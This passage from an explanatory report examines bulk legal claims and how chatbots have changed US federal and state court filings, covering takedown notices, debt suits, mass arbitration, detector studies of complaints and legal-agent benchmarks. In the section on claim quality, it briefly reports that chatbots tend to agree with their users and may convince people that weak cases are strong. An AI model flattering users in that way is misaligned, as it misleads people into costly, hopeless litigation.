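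Most of the claims were probably still valid, since more than two-thirds concerned file-sharing sites. But senders had little reason to check for invalid ones, because a sender owes damages only for knowingly making a false statement, and the researchers found no counter-notices in their samples. Specialist agents sent 92 per cent of the requests, whereas in the early 2000s owners had sent nearly all requests themselves. One agent, MarkMonitor, sent 57,555 requests about four file-sharing sites that had already closed.

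People made mistakes even more often than machines. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70 per cent were doubtful. One person had sent more than half of the sample, and none of that person's requests was about copyright. Without those requests, the figure was still 37 per cent. Karaganis told TorrentFreak, a news site about file sharing, that the trouble with automation is scale, which leaves no room for meaningful human review (*28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*).

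The scale is now much larger. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search received more than five billion requests in 2025, 3.2 billion of them from one agent, Link-Busters. Google removed 54 per cent of the links and blocked another 35 per cent in advance because they weren't in its index yet. Link-Busters has a good record for accuracy, so the share of wrong requests may well be lower than in 2013. But there is little sign that the notices have made pirate sites give up. The sites keep creating new addresses, which the agents' software tries to predict.

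The law behind the takedown system became weaker in March 2026, when the Supreme Court held that an internet provider isn't liable just because it keeps serving customers it knows are copying music. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), two justices warned that providers now have little reason to follow the takedown rules. One lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* thinks providers would still be unwise to ignore notices. If the justices are right, platforms will treat notices more sceptically, which would help users with lawful pages and hurt copyright owners with good claims.

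### BitTorrent suits

Some copyright owners record the internet addresses of computers that share a film over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, and sue the unknown users as "John Does". A judge then orders the internet provider to name the account holders, and the owner's lawyers write to them. Sag (2015), in *Copyright Trolling, An Empirical Study*, reports that most settlements were between $2,000 and $4,000. A court can award up to $150,000 for wilfully copying one film, so few people want to risk a trial.

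Sag sums up the business in a formula:

profit = N × (P × Y − Cv) − Cf

N is the number of defendants, P is the average settlement, and Y is the share of defendants who settle. Cv is the cost of identifying and pursuing each defendant, and Cf is the fixed cost of the case. Suppose an owner sues 1,000 people in one case, with a fixed cost of $20,000 and a further $100 for each defendant. If 40 per cent of them settle for $3,000 each, the profit is $1.08 million. If the judge requires a separate suit for each person, adding $400 per defendant, the profit is still $680,000.

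Courts did come to insist on something like this. Owners sued 43,124 account holders in 2010 but only about 6,700 in 2015, according to TorrentFreak's *People Sued for Piracy in United States Drops 84% Since 2010* (2016). But they kept suing, in smaller cases. *Defense Against the Dark Arts of Copyright Trolling* (Sag and Haskell, 2018) reports 77 John Doe copyright suits in 2010 and 2,930 in 2015, or 58 per cent of all copyright cases in the federal courts that year. Because of the extra cost, tens of thousands of people were spared a demand, but the courts had far more cases to handle.

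Sharing a film without permission is usually a clear infringement, but it is much less clear who did it, because an internet address identifies an account and not the person using it. Sag and Haskell argue that the owners' evidence is often too poor to survive a trial and that innocent people settle as well as guilty ones. In TorrentFreak's *Law Professor Shows How to Fight Copyright Trolls* (2017), Sag estimates that an ordinary lawyer needs 50 to 100 hours to work out how to answer such a case. At the average American rate of $292 an hour, a defendant would spend at least $14,600 to avoid paying about $3,000. Sag and Haskell wrote their article partly as a manual for defendants. AI could give the same advice to everyone who gets a letter, which should reduce what an owner with weak evidence can demand.

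The record industry had brought similar suits from 2003 to 2008 and sent demands to more than 35,000 people, but it wanted them to go back to buying music. The film companies that followed were more interested in the settlements. One of them sued 24,500 people over *The Hurt Locker*. Its lawyers described their campaign as a way of creating a revenue stream, and a company that makes money this way has no reason to want the copying to stop.

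Very few companies bring these suits. Malibu Media, which makes pornographic films, filed 62 per cent of them in 2015 and 2016. Balganesh and Gelbach (2016), in *Debunking the Myth of the Copyright Troll Apocalypse*, object that this outlier distorts Sag's account of the trend. But it matters that one company can have such an effect, and Strike 3, another pornography company, now does too. It filed 4,088 suits in 2025 and has brought more than half of all American copyright suits in recent years, according to TorrentFreak's *Strike 3’s Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025*.

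### Debt collection

In American debt collection, firms use cheap legal work to sue individuals. A lender, or a firm that has bought old debts, files nearly identical lawsuits against thousands of people. If someone doesn't respond, the court usually gives the firm a default judgment, so it wins without having to prove its case at trial. The firm can then try to take the money from the person's wages or bank account.

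Daniel Wilf-Townsend conducted the first nationwide study of these plaintiffs, using millions of cases from hundreds of jurisdictions. In many court systems, ten private filers brought between a fifth and a third of all civil cases, according to the abstract published by the consumer group Public Citizen. Defendants rarely contested the claims, and the plaintiffs won the overwhelming majority. *Decreasing Supply to the Assembly Line of Debt Collection Litigation* (2022), a response to the study, points out that American courts have had large numbers of debt cases and defaults since the country's beginnings. Computers and AI can therefore enlarge a problem that predates them.

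Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation* reports that between 95 and 99 per cent of defendants in California's debt cases have no lawyer. The state's small claims courts, where a tenant can pursue a deposit on fairly equal terms, do little to help them. Collectors use lawyers, so even very small debts generally go to the ordinary civil courts, which have more complicated forms and procedures.

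Collectors' lawyers don't necessarily know the cases they handle. *The Pervasive and Troubling Use of Coverage Attorneys in Assembly-Line Litigation* (Rosenbloom, 2026) describes how collection firms rely on staff who aren't lawyers and send substitute attorneys to hearings. *Putting Railroad Justice Back on Track* (Issacharoff and Martin) calls the general problem "asymmetric aggregation", in which the firm spreads its costs over thousands of cases while each defendant has to start from nothing.

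Many of these people do owe the money, and lenders who can collect debts may charge less interest. But a default judgment is poor evidence that a claim was valid. Suppose a firm sues 1,000 people, of whom 50 have already paid. If 800 don't respond, including 40 of those who have paid, the firm will probably win against all 40, so it has little reason to spend money finding them beforehand.

Courts have struggled to fix this with better procedure. A study summarised by the Debt Collection Lab found that a Texas court rule for debt cases had no significant effect on the number of filings, the size of judgments or the share of cases dismissed. Wilf-Townsend suggests that courts should act more like a government agency and investigate claims themselves, instead of waiting for a defendant who probably won't appear. Public Citizen reported that the American Law Institute, an influential body of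 lawyers and judges, has started a project on how courts should handle such cases.

AI could easily make matters worse. Firms have tended not to sue over debts below $500 because suing cost too much, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to evidence that corporate filers already use AI. A free chatbot could also write a decent response for a debtor in a minute, but the debtor first has to open the letter, understand that ignoring it means losing, and believe that a response is worth the trouble.

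### Mass arbitration

Many companies' contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and forbid customers or workers to bring class actions. This once ended most small claims. Glover (2022), in *Mass Arbitration*, gives the example of Uber drivers who wanted to claim unpaid wages. The filing fee was $1,500 per driver, so it made no sense for a driver or a lawyer to pay it upfront for a single claim.

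However, companies had usually agreed to pay most or all of the arbitration fees, partly to make the system look fair. Lawyers realised they could sign up thousands of people and file all their claims at once. According to Public Citizen, the delivery company DoorDash faced 5,010 individual claims from its workers in 2020 and tried to avoid paying the fees. Mondaq's *Mass Arbitration*, by lawyers who defend companies, puts the fees for 10,000 claims under one arbitration body's old rules at more than $15 million.

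Suppose 10,000 customers each claim a $200 overcharge. The claims total $2 million, but the company must pay $15 million in fees before an arbitrator decides any of them. It would therefore save money by settling for anything less than $1,500 per customer, however few of the claims are good. The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains in *Mass Arbitration Shakedown* (2023) that even frivolous claims can force a settlement in this way. Public Citizen replies that companies brought this on themselves by banning class actions. Both are right, because the fees restored bargaining power that the contracts had taken from customers with good claims, but also gave it to customers with bad ones.

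The arbitration bodies and the courts have since reduced that power:

- **Lower fees.** The American Arbitration Association changed its prices in January 2024. ACC Docket, a magazine for companies' in-house lawyers, gives a charge of between $100 and $325 for each case, possibly on top of a reduced filing fee. For 10,000 claims, that charge comes to between $1 million and $3.25 million.
- **Refusing to pay.** Thousands of customers filed claims against Samsung, which refused to pay its share of the fees. In *Wallrich v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the customers couldn't force it to arbitrate. If other courts agree, a company may be able to escape the bill simply by not paying it.
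- **Batches.** Some rules let arbitrators decide a few test cases, or small groups of claims, before the rest. This saves money, but it can also help a company to stall. If 10,000 claims go through in batches of 50 and each batch takes four months, the last customer waits 67 years. Rogers (2024) proposes changing the size of the batches when the parties fail to settle, and eventually sending the claims back to court.

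It is hard to say whether mass arbitration has made companies behave better. A settlement can end thousands of claims before anyone finds out how many were valid, and it doesn't have to change how the company behaves. ACC Docket says that the only real winners are the claimants' lawyers. Its readers work for the companies that pay, so we shouldn't take its word for it. But a lawyer who takes a share of 10,000 settlements can earn a lot from claims that bring each client a few hundred dollars.

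According to a Mondaq article, generative AI now helps law firms produce individualised claims at scale. This makes it harder for a company to get a whole group of claims thrown out on the grounds that they are identical.

### Claims-management companies

Schmitz and colleagues note that claims-management companies, which file in bulk for a share of the proceeds, handle personal injury claims in Britain as well as flight delay claims. They also acted for British customers whose banks had mis-sold them insurance. The companies mainly have to find clients and do the paperwork, and don't have to persuade anyone that the law is on the client's side.

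Flight delays suit this model especially well. European rules set fixed compensation of €250, €400 or €600, mostly according to flight distance, so nobody has to argue about how much the passenger lost. The length of the delay is easy to check. The main dispute is whether something outside the airline's control caused the delay, and the airline knows much more about that than the passenger.

Whether clients gain depends on what they would have done otherwise, which a company's success rate doesn't show. Suppose a company wins €250 for each of 100 passengers and keeps 30 per cent. If 60 of them would never have claimed, those 60 gain €10,500 in total. If the other 40 would have filled in the airline's own form and got the full amount, they lose €3,000 in total. A company that mostly reaches people who had given up helps them, but one that advertises above the airline's own form in a search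 engine may mostly be charging people for something they could get free.

A customer who complains about an insurance policy through a claims company and gets 70 per cent of an unexpected payment may be delighted, even if they could have received all of it by filling in a free form. The bank has to search its records whenever a claims company sends a template letter for somebody who never bought a policy.

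AI makes the paperwork cheaper, so competition should push the companies' share down. If it fell from 30 to 5 per cent in the example, the 60 passengers would gain €14,250 and the other 40 would lose only €500. That drop depends on passengers comparing prices, which people don't always do when the money feels like a windfall.

### When bulk enforcement works

Clear rights help, but less than one might expect. The law on unpaid debts and pirated films is quite clear, and the mistakes are mostly about facts, such as who used the computer or whether someone has already paid. How easily somebody can check those facts matters more, as does whether the sender of a mistaken claim faces any consequences.

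| | Typical mistake | Who has to catch it | Cost of a mistake to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown notices | Wrong file, or a lawful use | The platform or its user | Almost nothing |
| BitTorrent suits | Wrong person | The defendant, probably with a lawyer | Mostly the cost of filing |
| Debt suits | Wrong person or amount | The defendant, who rarely responds | Mostly the cost of filing |
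| Mass arbitration | Claimant lost nothing | An arbitrator, after the company has paid | Little under the old fees |
| Flight-delay claims | Delay too short, or outside the airline's control | The airline, from its own records | The unpaid work on the claim |

Flight-delay claims work best because the airline can reject a bad claim cheaply, which leaves a company that works for a share of the proceeds with nothing. Paying by a share of the proceeds isn't enough by itself, since it also attracts lawyers to bad claims when defendants find it cheaper to settle than to fight.

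Equal tools help only if both sides use them. Google and the takedown agents both have excellent software, but the person whose page disappears has no part in the exchange. Debtors with excellent legal AI could still lose by default if they don't respond to the lawsuit. Companies facing mass arbitration, by contrast, had the money and lawyers to get the rules changed within a few years. We should therefore expect institutions to respond faster when cheap claims hurt large firms than when they hurt people who don't respond to them.

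It also matters who selects the claims. A tenant knows whether the landlord kept the deposit, while an agent that selects 10,000 strangers from a database has little information about any of them. An AI legal agent could check each case far more cheaply than a junior lawyer could, but it probably won't unless bad claims cost its operator money.

A few filers bring a large share of these claims, which makes them easier to supervise. One agent sends most of the takedown requests to Google, one company brings most American copyright suits, and ten firms can account for a third of a court's civil cases. A court or regulator could check a random sample of each large filer's claims by hand. Urban and colleagues estimated the faults in 108 million requests from a sample of only 1,826.

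## Court data since chatbots became common

Debt collectors and patent owners pursued claims in bulk long before chatbots could write a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Now almost anyone can have a chatbot write one, and five groups of researchers have looked for the effects. People often confuse three questions about the results: whether AI has led to more lawsuits, whether the additional lawsuits are weaker, and whether there are now more lawsuits than is good for society. The evidence is fairly good on the first question, mixed on the second and almost non-existent on the third.

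### More people are suing without a lawyer

The American federal courts are the easiest to study because they publish detailed records of their cases. Suing there without help is hard. Filing costs $405, and the complaint has to give enough facts to make the claim plausible.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases going back to 2004, excluding prisoners' cases and mass product-liability litigation. Self-represented litigants appeared in about 11 per cent of cases for almost two decades, and in 11.4 per cent in the court year that ended in September 2023. The share then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025.

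Self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. Nearly all the growth came from claimants, while the number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly. This makes sense if chatbots mainly help people start lawsuits, since defendants don't choose to be in court. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any single year from 2005 to 2022, so a change in one court's rules can't explain the rise.

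Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million filings and found that self-represented claimants brought 11.33 per cent of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94 per cent afterwards. The second figure is close to Shah and Levy's partly by coincidence, because it is an average over nearly three years and theirs covers only the last of those years. By the summer of 2025, the share in Cohen-Sasson's data was 22.3 per cent. The share had been rising by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT's release, and it rose by about three points a year afterwards. There was no clear jump at the release itself, as one would expect if people took up a new tool gradually.

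Self-representation has increased most in suits that take a lot of writing. Zhang and colleagues report that self-represented claimants brought 38 per cent of civil rights cases in 2025, up from an average of 26 per cent between 2010 and 2022. In intellectual property cases, the share rose only from 2.9 to 3.4 per cent. It fell in social security appeals, where lawyers with capped fees handle most claims.

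### New claimants and people who used to hire lawyers

A rise in self-represented cases doesn't necessarily mean more cases, because some of these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues use a simple model to separate the two groups. A person has a legal problem worth v. Hiring a lawyer costs p and succeeds with probability πL. Going to court alone succeeds with a lower probability, πS, and takes drafting work worth d, which AI reduces by a fraction a. The person goes to court alone if

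(1 − a)d / πS ≤ v ≤ (p − (1 − a)d) / (πL − πS)

People give up on claims below this range because drafting them isn't worth the effort, while claims above it have enough at stake to justify a lawyer's fee.

Suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 60 per cent of the time, while someone acting alone wins 30 per cent of the time and spends $1,500 worth of effort on drafting. Without AI, people go to court alone over claims worth between $5,000 and $15,000. If AI cuts the drafting effort to $300 worth, the range becomes $1,000 to $19,000. People with claims between $1,000 and $5,000 now sue when they otherwise wouldn't have, and those with claims between $15,000 and $19,000 sue alone instead of hiring a lawyer.

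Of these two groups, only new claimants add cases to the queue. But when somebody with a $16,000 claim drops their lawyer, their chance of winning falls from 60 to 30 per cent. The choice is still sensible, because saving the lawyer's fee leaves the claimant $900 better off on average. The defendant, however, now expects to pay $4,800 in damages instead of $9,600. AI could therefore weaken deterrence for claims of this size even as it strengthens it for smaller ones.

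If many people were dropping their lawyers, we would expect fewer cases with lawyers on both sides. Whether their number has fallen depends on the starting date of the comparison.

| Comparison | Self-represented cases | Represented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy: 2005–2022 average to 2025 | +79% | about +7% |
| Cohen-Sasson: average quarter before and after ChatGPT | +55% | −3% |
| Zhang and colleagues: 2022 to 2025 | +86% | +21% |
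| Zhang and colleagues: 2019 to 2025 | +62% | −3% |

Because represented filings were unusually low in 2022, they appear to have grown strongly since then but hardly at all over a longer period. The safest reading is that few people have stopped using lawyers, or that new represented cases have replaced the ones lost. Household spending on legal services is consistent with this. According to Zhang and colleagues, it was 12 per cent above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, although it was already 9 per cent above in 2022.

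### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy say they don't identify a causal effect. Everybody got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there are no courts without it to use as a comparison. They rely instead on how stable the figures were before then. But their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven". Georgetown Law objects that the paper goes further than its data allow and ignores older reasons why people sue without lawyers, such as the state of the economy.

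Zhang and colleagues have the best answer so far. They work for micro1, which publishes tests of legal AI, but their court figures come from public records. They compare ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. A court backlog or new rule would probably affect both. Prisoners nearly always file without a lawyer, and most presumably can't use a chatbot.

The researchers found that, compared with 2022, self-representation in ordinary cases had risen relative to prisoners' petitions by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The two rates had already been converging slightly, and correcting for this reduces the 2025 figure to 5.7 points. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in various earlier years, they never found a change as large.

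The comparison has two weaknesses. First, more than 90 per cent of prisoners' cases were already self-represented, so this share could hardly have risen by six points. The researchers partly deal with this by measuring the change in odds, which also shows a large relative increase. Second, and more seriously, rising debts or a weak job market would affect people outside prison much more than people inside, so the comparison can't rule out Georgetown Law's economic explanation.

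Other evidence weakens that explanation. Shah and Levy cite earlier research in which the self-represented share barely changed during the Great Recession, when far more people were in financial trouble. Debt could still account for some of the growth in foreclosure and consumer credit cases, but it doesn't explain why civil rights cases grew so much.

If government agencies pursue fewer discrimination complaints, some of the people who made them will go to court on their own. Cutbacks in federal enforcement by the administration that took office in January 2025 could therefore have added to that year's figures, but they can't explain why the share had already risen by three points in the year to September 2024.

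Immigration policy certainly affected the number of immigration cases. Detained immigrants filed many petitions during the recent enforcement surge, and Zhang and colleagues count 12,479 immigration cases in 2025, compared with an average of 3,316 before 2023. These cases were a small part of the total. Shah and Levy also got similar results when they left out Vermont, where a group of self-represented immigrants had chosen to file.

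AI therefore very likely raised the number of self-represented federal cases, though the size of the effect is uncertain. If AI caused the whole difference of 5.7 to 6.6 points, it was responsible for 14,000 to 16,000 of the roughly 247,000 ordinary civil cases in those 89 districts in 2025. Without AI, some of those would have gone ahead with a lawyer.

### How to tell whether AI wrote a complaint

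If AI is behind the increase, more complaints should contain AI-written text. Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then two in 2023, seven in 2024, 21 in 2025 and 36, or 18 per cent, in early 2026. With a sample of only 200, sampling error alone means the true figure for early 2026 could be anywhere from about 13 to 24 per cent.

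The sample also contains too few self-represented litigants. It comes from an online archive that relies on users of a browser extension to upload documents, and most of those users are lawyers, journalists or researchers. If self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the 18 per cent figure is too low.

Georgetown Law calls AI-text detectors a suspect method. They disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers, many of whom go to court without a lawyer. They also miss much AI text. In one test, paraphrasing cut a detector's success rate from 70.3 to 4.6 per cent. The single false alarm among 800 older complaints is a good reply to the concern about false flags, but lawyers wrote most of those complaints, so they don't really test for bias against non-native speakers. The older complaints also can't show how much AI text the detector misses.

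*AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary by researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shows how unreliable AI-text detectors can be. The researchers ran one detector at different settings on the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, and it flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of them as written by AI. Legal writing is especially difficult to classify because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard phrases, which leaves fewer clues. Detector companies may also not have trained their products on legal documents.

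The researchers chose their settings using court filings that they knew involved AI because judges had found invented citations in them. There were nearly 1,000 of these filings, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). The researchers then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT.

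Known cases help correct for a detector's errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector flags 5 per cent of the old complaints and 85 per cent of complaints known to involve AI. If it flags 37 per cent of this year's complaints, the share that involves AI is about (37 − 5) / (85 − 5), or 40 per cent. A stricter setting would flag fewer complaints in all three groups, but the calculation should still give roughly the same answer.

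The Stanford estimate of more than a third for 2026, up from close to zero in 2022, comes from this method. Focal News reports that the figure for Santa Clara's self-represented litigants rose from 19 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent in 2026, compared with about a third of lawyers' complaints in 2026. These figures may be too low, because people whose filings contain invented citations are careless, and somebody who checks and rewrites a chatbot's draft will leave fewer traces.

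High AI use doesn't show that AI causes lawsuits, because people who would have sued anyway now use chatbots for the same reason they use them for job applications. Even if all of Santa Clara's self-represented litigants used AI, it might not have caused any additional cases.

Cohen-Sasson uses a simpler score instead of commercial detectors, so anyone can see how it works. The score combines three measures: how much sentence length varies, how often words typical of chatbots appear, and how varied the vocabulary is. A complaint is flagged if its average rank on the three is above the 75th percentile. The sample is 12,842 complaints by self-represented claimants in civil rights cases and in suits under various other federal statutes. After ChatGPT's release, the share flagged rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints, but by only 4.3 points among complaints on the courts'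 standard forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

The score also flagged some complaints from before ChatGPT, and it misses people who use AI for research and then write in their own words. Both the flagged and unflagged groups therefore include some complaints prepared with AI and some prepared without it.

The claimant's name was new to the sample in 79.4 per cent of flagged complaints, compared with 70.2 per cent of the others. This suggests that AI is bringing in new litigants more than it is helping habitual ones file more, so court orders against individual filers would not affect most of the growth. However, a name new to this sample may belong to someone who has sued many times elsewhere.

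The newcomers aren't especially poor. The share of self-represented claimants who got the filing fee waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. The number of waivers still rose by about 30 per cent because there were many more claimants.

### State courts and other countries

State courts matter far more to most people than federal courts do, but their data are much worse. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. That increase is several times the number of civil cases federal courts receive in a year.

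The increase probably has little to do with chatbots. Contract disputes drove it, and they include the debt collection suits that firms file in bulk. Self-representation in federal courts had also barely changed at that point. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that administrators don't know whether AI is leading to more cases. Thompson predicted that AI would increase accident claims more than contract claims. These figures show the opposite, but 2023 is too early for a fair test.

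Outside the United States, most of the evidence comes from officials' impressions. Schmitz and colleagues found the 84 surges by searching for reports across 2,288 government services in 12 countries, using language models to find the reports and people to check them. The surges were in 11 jurisdictions, and 19 of them were in courts and legal services. Officials blamed AI for 58 of the 84.

Some of Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, reported a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 and largely attributed it to AI. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win.

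The collection shows that many officials in different countries have noticed similar surges, but it can't show how common the surges are or how much AI contributes to them. The researchers looked for surges that somebody had blamed on AI, so services without a surge don't appear. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT came out. Officials may also blame AI too readily, because a chatbot's style is easy to notice in letters that people might have written for another reason, such as a change in benefit rules.

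### More documents in each case

A court's workload depends on how much happens in each case after filing, as well as on the number of cases. Federal courts keep a docket for each case, a list of every motion, response, order and hearing. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to their cases and counted the entries in each case's first 180 days. They have complete data for 54 of the 94 federal districts, and those 54 receive about 80 per cent of self-represented cases.

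By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 per cent more entries per court than before AI. The average increase over the whole period since ChatGPT's release was only 64 per cent, so the growth is very recent. Most of the 158 per cent increase came from the larger number of cases, but the average case also had 38 per cent more entries (23.3, up from 16.9).

Docket entries in cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. This fits the prediction by Curl and colleagues that cheaper legal work leads both sides to produce more of it. But a docket entry could be a two-line notice or a 60-page motion, and the count doesn't show what either cost to produce. To test for a spending race, researchers would also need lawyers' bills.

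Despite the extra documents, cases aren't taking longer. The shares of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days and within a year were about the same as in 2015 to 2019. This doesn't rule out a growing burden on the courts, because waits may not grow much until a court is nearly full. Judges may also be keeping up by spending less time on each case, which the docket wouldn't show.

### Whether the extra claims are weaker

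If cheap drafting attracted a lot of hopeless claims, self-represented litigants should now be losing more often. Shah and Levy found no clear sign of this. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, the results before and after ChatGPT's release were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
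| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Slightly larger shares of these cases now end in settlement or dismissal, and a slightly smaller share end in outright loss. Before chatbots became common, about 2,000 of these cases ended within 180 days each quarter, including 1,200 dismissals and 390 settlements. By mid-2025 there were more than 4,000, including over 2,500 dismissals and over 900 settlements. If the older kind of case kept ending in the same ways, judges dismissed about 65 per cent of the extra cases and about 25 per cent settled. The extra cases were therefore not obviously worse than the old ones, which were already very likely to fail.

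Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 per cent of the others. Flagged complaints were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8 per cent compared with 39.0 per cent). They looked more professional, with about six legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4, but this didn't help. Among the few cases with a clear winner, claimants won three of 47 with flagged complaints and 28 of 333 with the rest, a difference too small to mean anything.

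Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations. Chatbots write legal prose well but are worse at setting out the particular facts that make a claim plausible, which federal judges look for. Easier drafting may also attract weaker claims. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so someone with a poor case may come to believe it is a good one. The data can't show which of these explanations is right. If the problem is the drafting, better AI would fix it, but an AI legal agent that agrees too readily with its clients might write better and better complaints in hopeless cases.

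Part of the difference may come from timing. Cohen-Sasson compares only cases that have ended, and dismissals tend to come early. If half of all complaints were dismissed after four months and the other half settled after 18, every case that had ended a year after filing would be a dismissal. AI use has been rising, so flagged complaints are probably more recent on average, and more of the slow flagged cases would still be pending. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by tracking every case for the same 180 days, but their results don't cover what happens after that.

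The two results are compatible. If about 14 per cent of complaints involve AI and judges dismiss them 7.5 percentage points more often than others, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point, well within the small changes that Shah and Levy found.

Neither study measures merit directly. Judges dismiss some good claims because the claimant chose the wrong court or missed a deadline. A person with a strong case becomes more likely to lose after dropping their lawyer, although the facts haven't changed. Settlements are just as hard to interpret, since a defendant may settle because the claim is good or because paying is cheaper than responding.

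In a better test, experienced lawyers would rate a random sample of self-represented claims from before and after 2022. They would need to read neutral summaries of the facts, so that the writing style didn't influence them. An even better test would offer AI help by lottery to people who contact a legal advice centre. Comparing the winners' filings with the losers' would show how many claims AI adds and how good those claims are.

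### Whether there are now too many claims

To answer this, we would have to add up the costs of harm, precautions and lawsuits, but court records cover only part of the cost of lawsuits. None of the five studies measures whether a higher chance of being sued makes anyone behave better.

Suppose AI adds 15,000 federal cases a year, and each costs the claimant, defendant and court a combined $20,000, for a total of $300 million. If employers, lenders and police departments respond by spending $50 million on precautions that prevent $400 million of harm, society is $50 million better off. If the same precautions prevent only $200 million of harm, society is $150 million worse off. Filings, dismissals and docket entries could be identical in both scenarios.

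Better evidence on the quality of claims wouldn't settle this either, because there can be too many valid claims. A fall in filings would be equally hard to interpret. If landlords returned deposits because they expected tenants to have AI legal agents, deposit cases would fall, and the technology would seem to have had no effect.

The kinds of cases that have grown offer a weak hint about whether the additional suits prevent harm. A lender can often correct a mistake on a customer's credit report cheaply, so consumer credit suits may be close to Shavell's example of harm that is easy to prevent. In civil rights cases, the defendant is often a public body that pays damages with taxpayers' money, and how strongly it responds to suits is less clear. But these are guesses about whole categories, and the additional suits within each could have quite different effects.

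A better study would compare places that got AI legal help at different times, as the study of patent demand letters compared states that passed laws in different years. General chatbots don't allow this comparison, but a specialised service could. For example, 40 counties could introduce an AI legal agent for deposit claims in a random order over two years. Researchers could then ask a random sample of tenants who had recently moved out whether they got their deposit back on time. Answers from tenants who never used the service would matter most, because a change in how landlords treated them would be deterrence.

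The survey would also have to check for unwanted effects. Landlords might raise rents, turn away tenants who seemed likely to complain, or stop charging for real damage. The researchers would need to know how much landlords spent on demands and lawsuits, including claims they paid before anyone filed. They would also need the hours judges and clerks spent on deposit cases. With those figures they could add up the costs and benefits for one kind of claim. The answer might not apply to civil rights suits or debt disputes, where the defendants and the harm are different.

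## What tests and deployed services show about how AI agents handle claims

People describe their claims to an AI legal agent before any court sees them, so the agent could filter out some of the claims that the cost of suing used to deter. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help, 300 with good claims and 700 with weak ones. If the agent encourages everyone, all 1,000 claims go ahead. If it dissuades 80 per cent of the people with weak claims and 10 per cent of those with good ones, 140 weak claims and 270 good ones go ahead. Researchers have tested how well AI does legal work far more thoroughly than they have tested whether it can tell good claims from weak ones.

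### Long legal tasks

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. The benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). In one task, the agent gets a short instruction and a folder of documents about a $458 million takeover. It must find the contract clauses that the takeover would trigger and write a memo for the board. Experts wrote 57 criteria for this task, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. Harvey justifies this rule by arguing that a memo covering eight of ten risks is less than 80 per cent useful, because the missing ones could change the terms of the deal.

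The testing company Vals AI runs a private set of 120 such tasks. Its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that the best model in the 19 November run, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 27 per cent of them, taking an average of 29 minutes and costing an average of $10.55 per task. Zhang and colleagues report a pass rate of about a quarter for the leading model in October. Vals AI has revised the test since its first version, so small changes in the score mean little.

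Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 per cent of the criteria. The public tasks have about 60 criteria each, so at that rate a typical answer misses about two. Some of those misses may be grading errors. Two older AI models grade the answers, and a grader that wrongly failed one in 100 correctly met criteria would reject about 45 per cent of perfect answers to a task with 60 criteria.

Small claims are also much simpler than takeovers. If an agent had to get eight things right in a letter about a $900 deposit, and got each right 96.3 per cent of the time, about 74 per cent of its letters would have no mistakes. The true share is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers. The same calculation would predict a pass rate of only 10 per cent on 60-item tasks. On this evidence, the best agents can probably do most of the paperwork for a simple claim, though somebody should still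 check it.

But the benchmark can't show whether an agent would screen out weak claims. Its instructions imitate those a law firm partner gives to a junior lawyer, so somebody has already decided that the work is worth doing. An agent could get full marks for a well-drafted complaint even if the case had almost no chance of succeeding.

Randomised trials have the same limitation. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had law students do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools made the students more productive in five of the six tasks, by 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview. The gains were especially large for writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints. Today's models are much better than o1-preview, so the gains may well be larger now. But the students were given their tasks, so they didn't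 have to decide whether to sue, and they knew more law than most tenants do.

### Invented and misused cases

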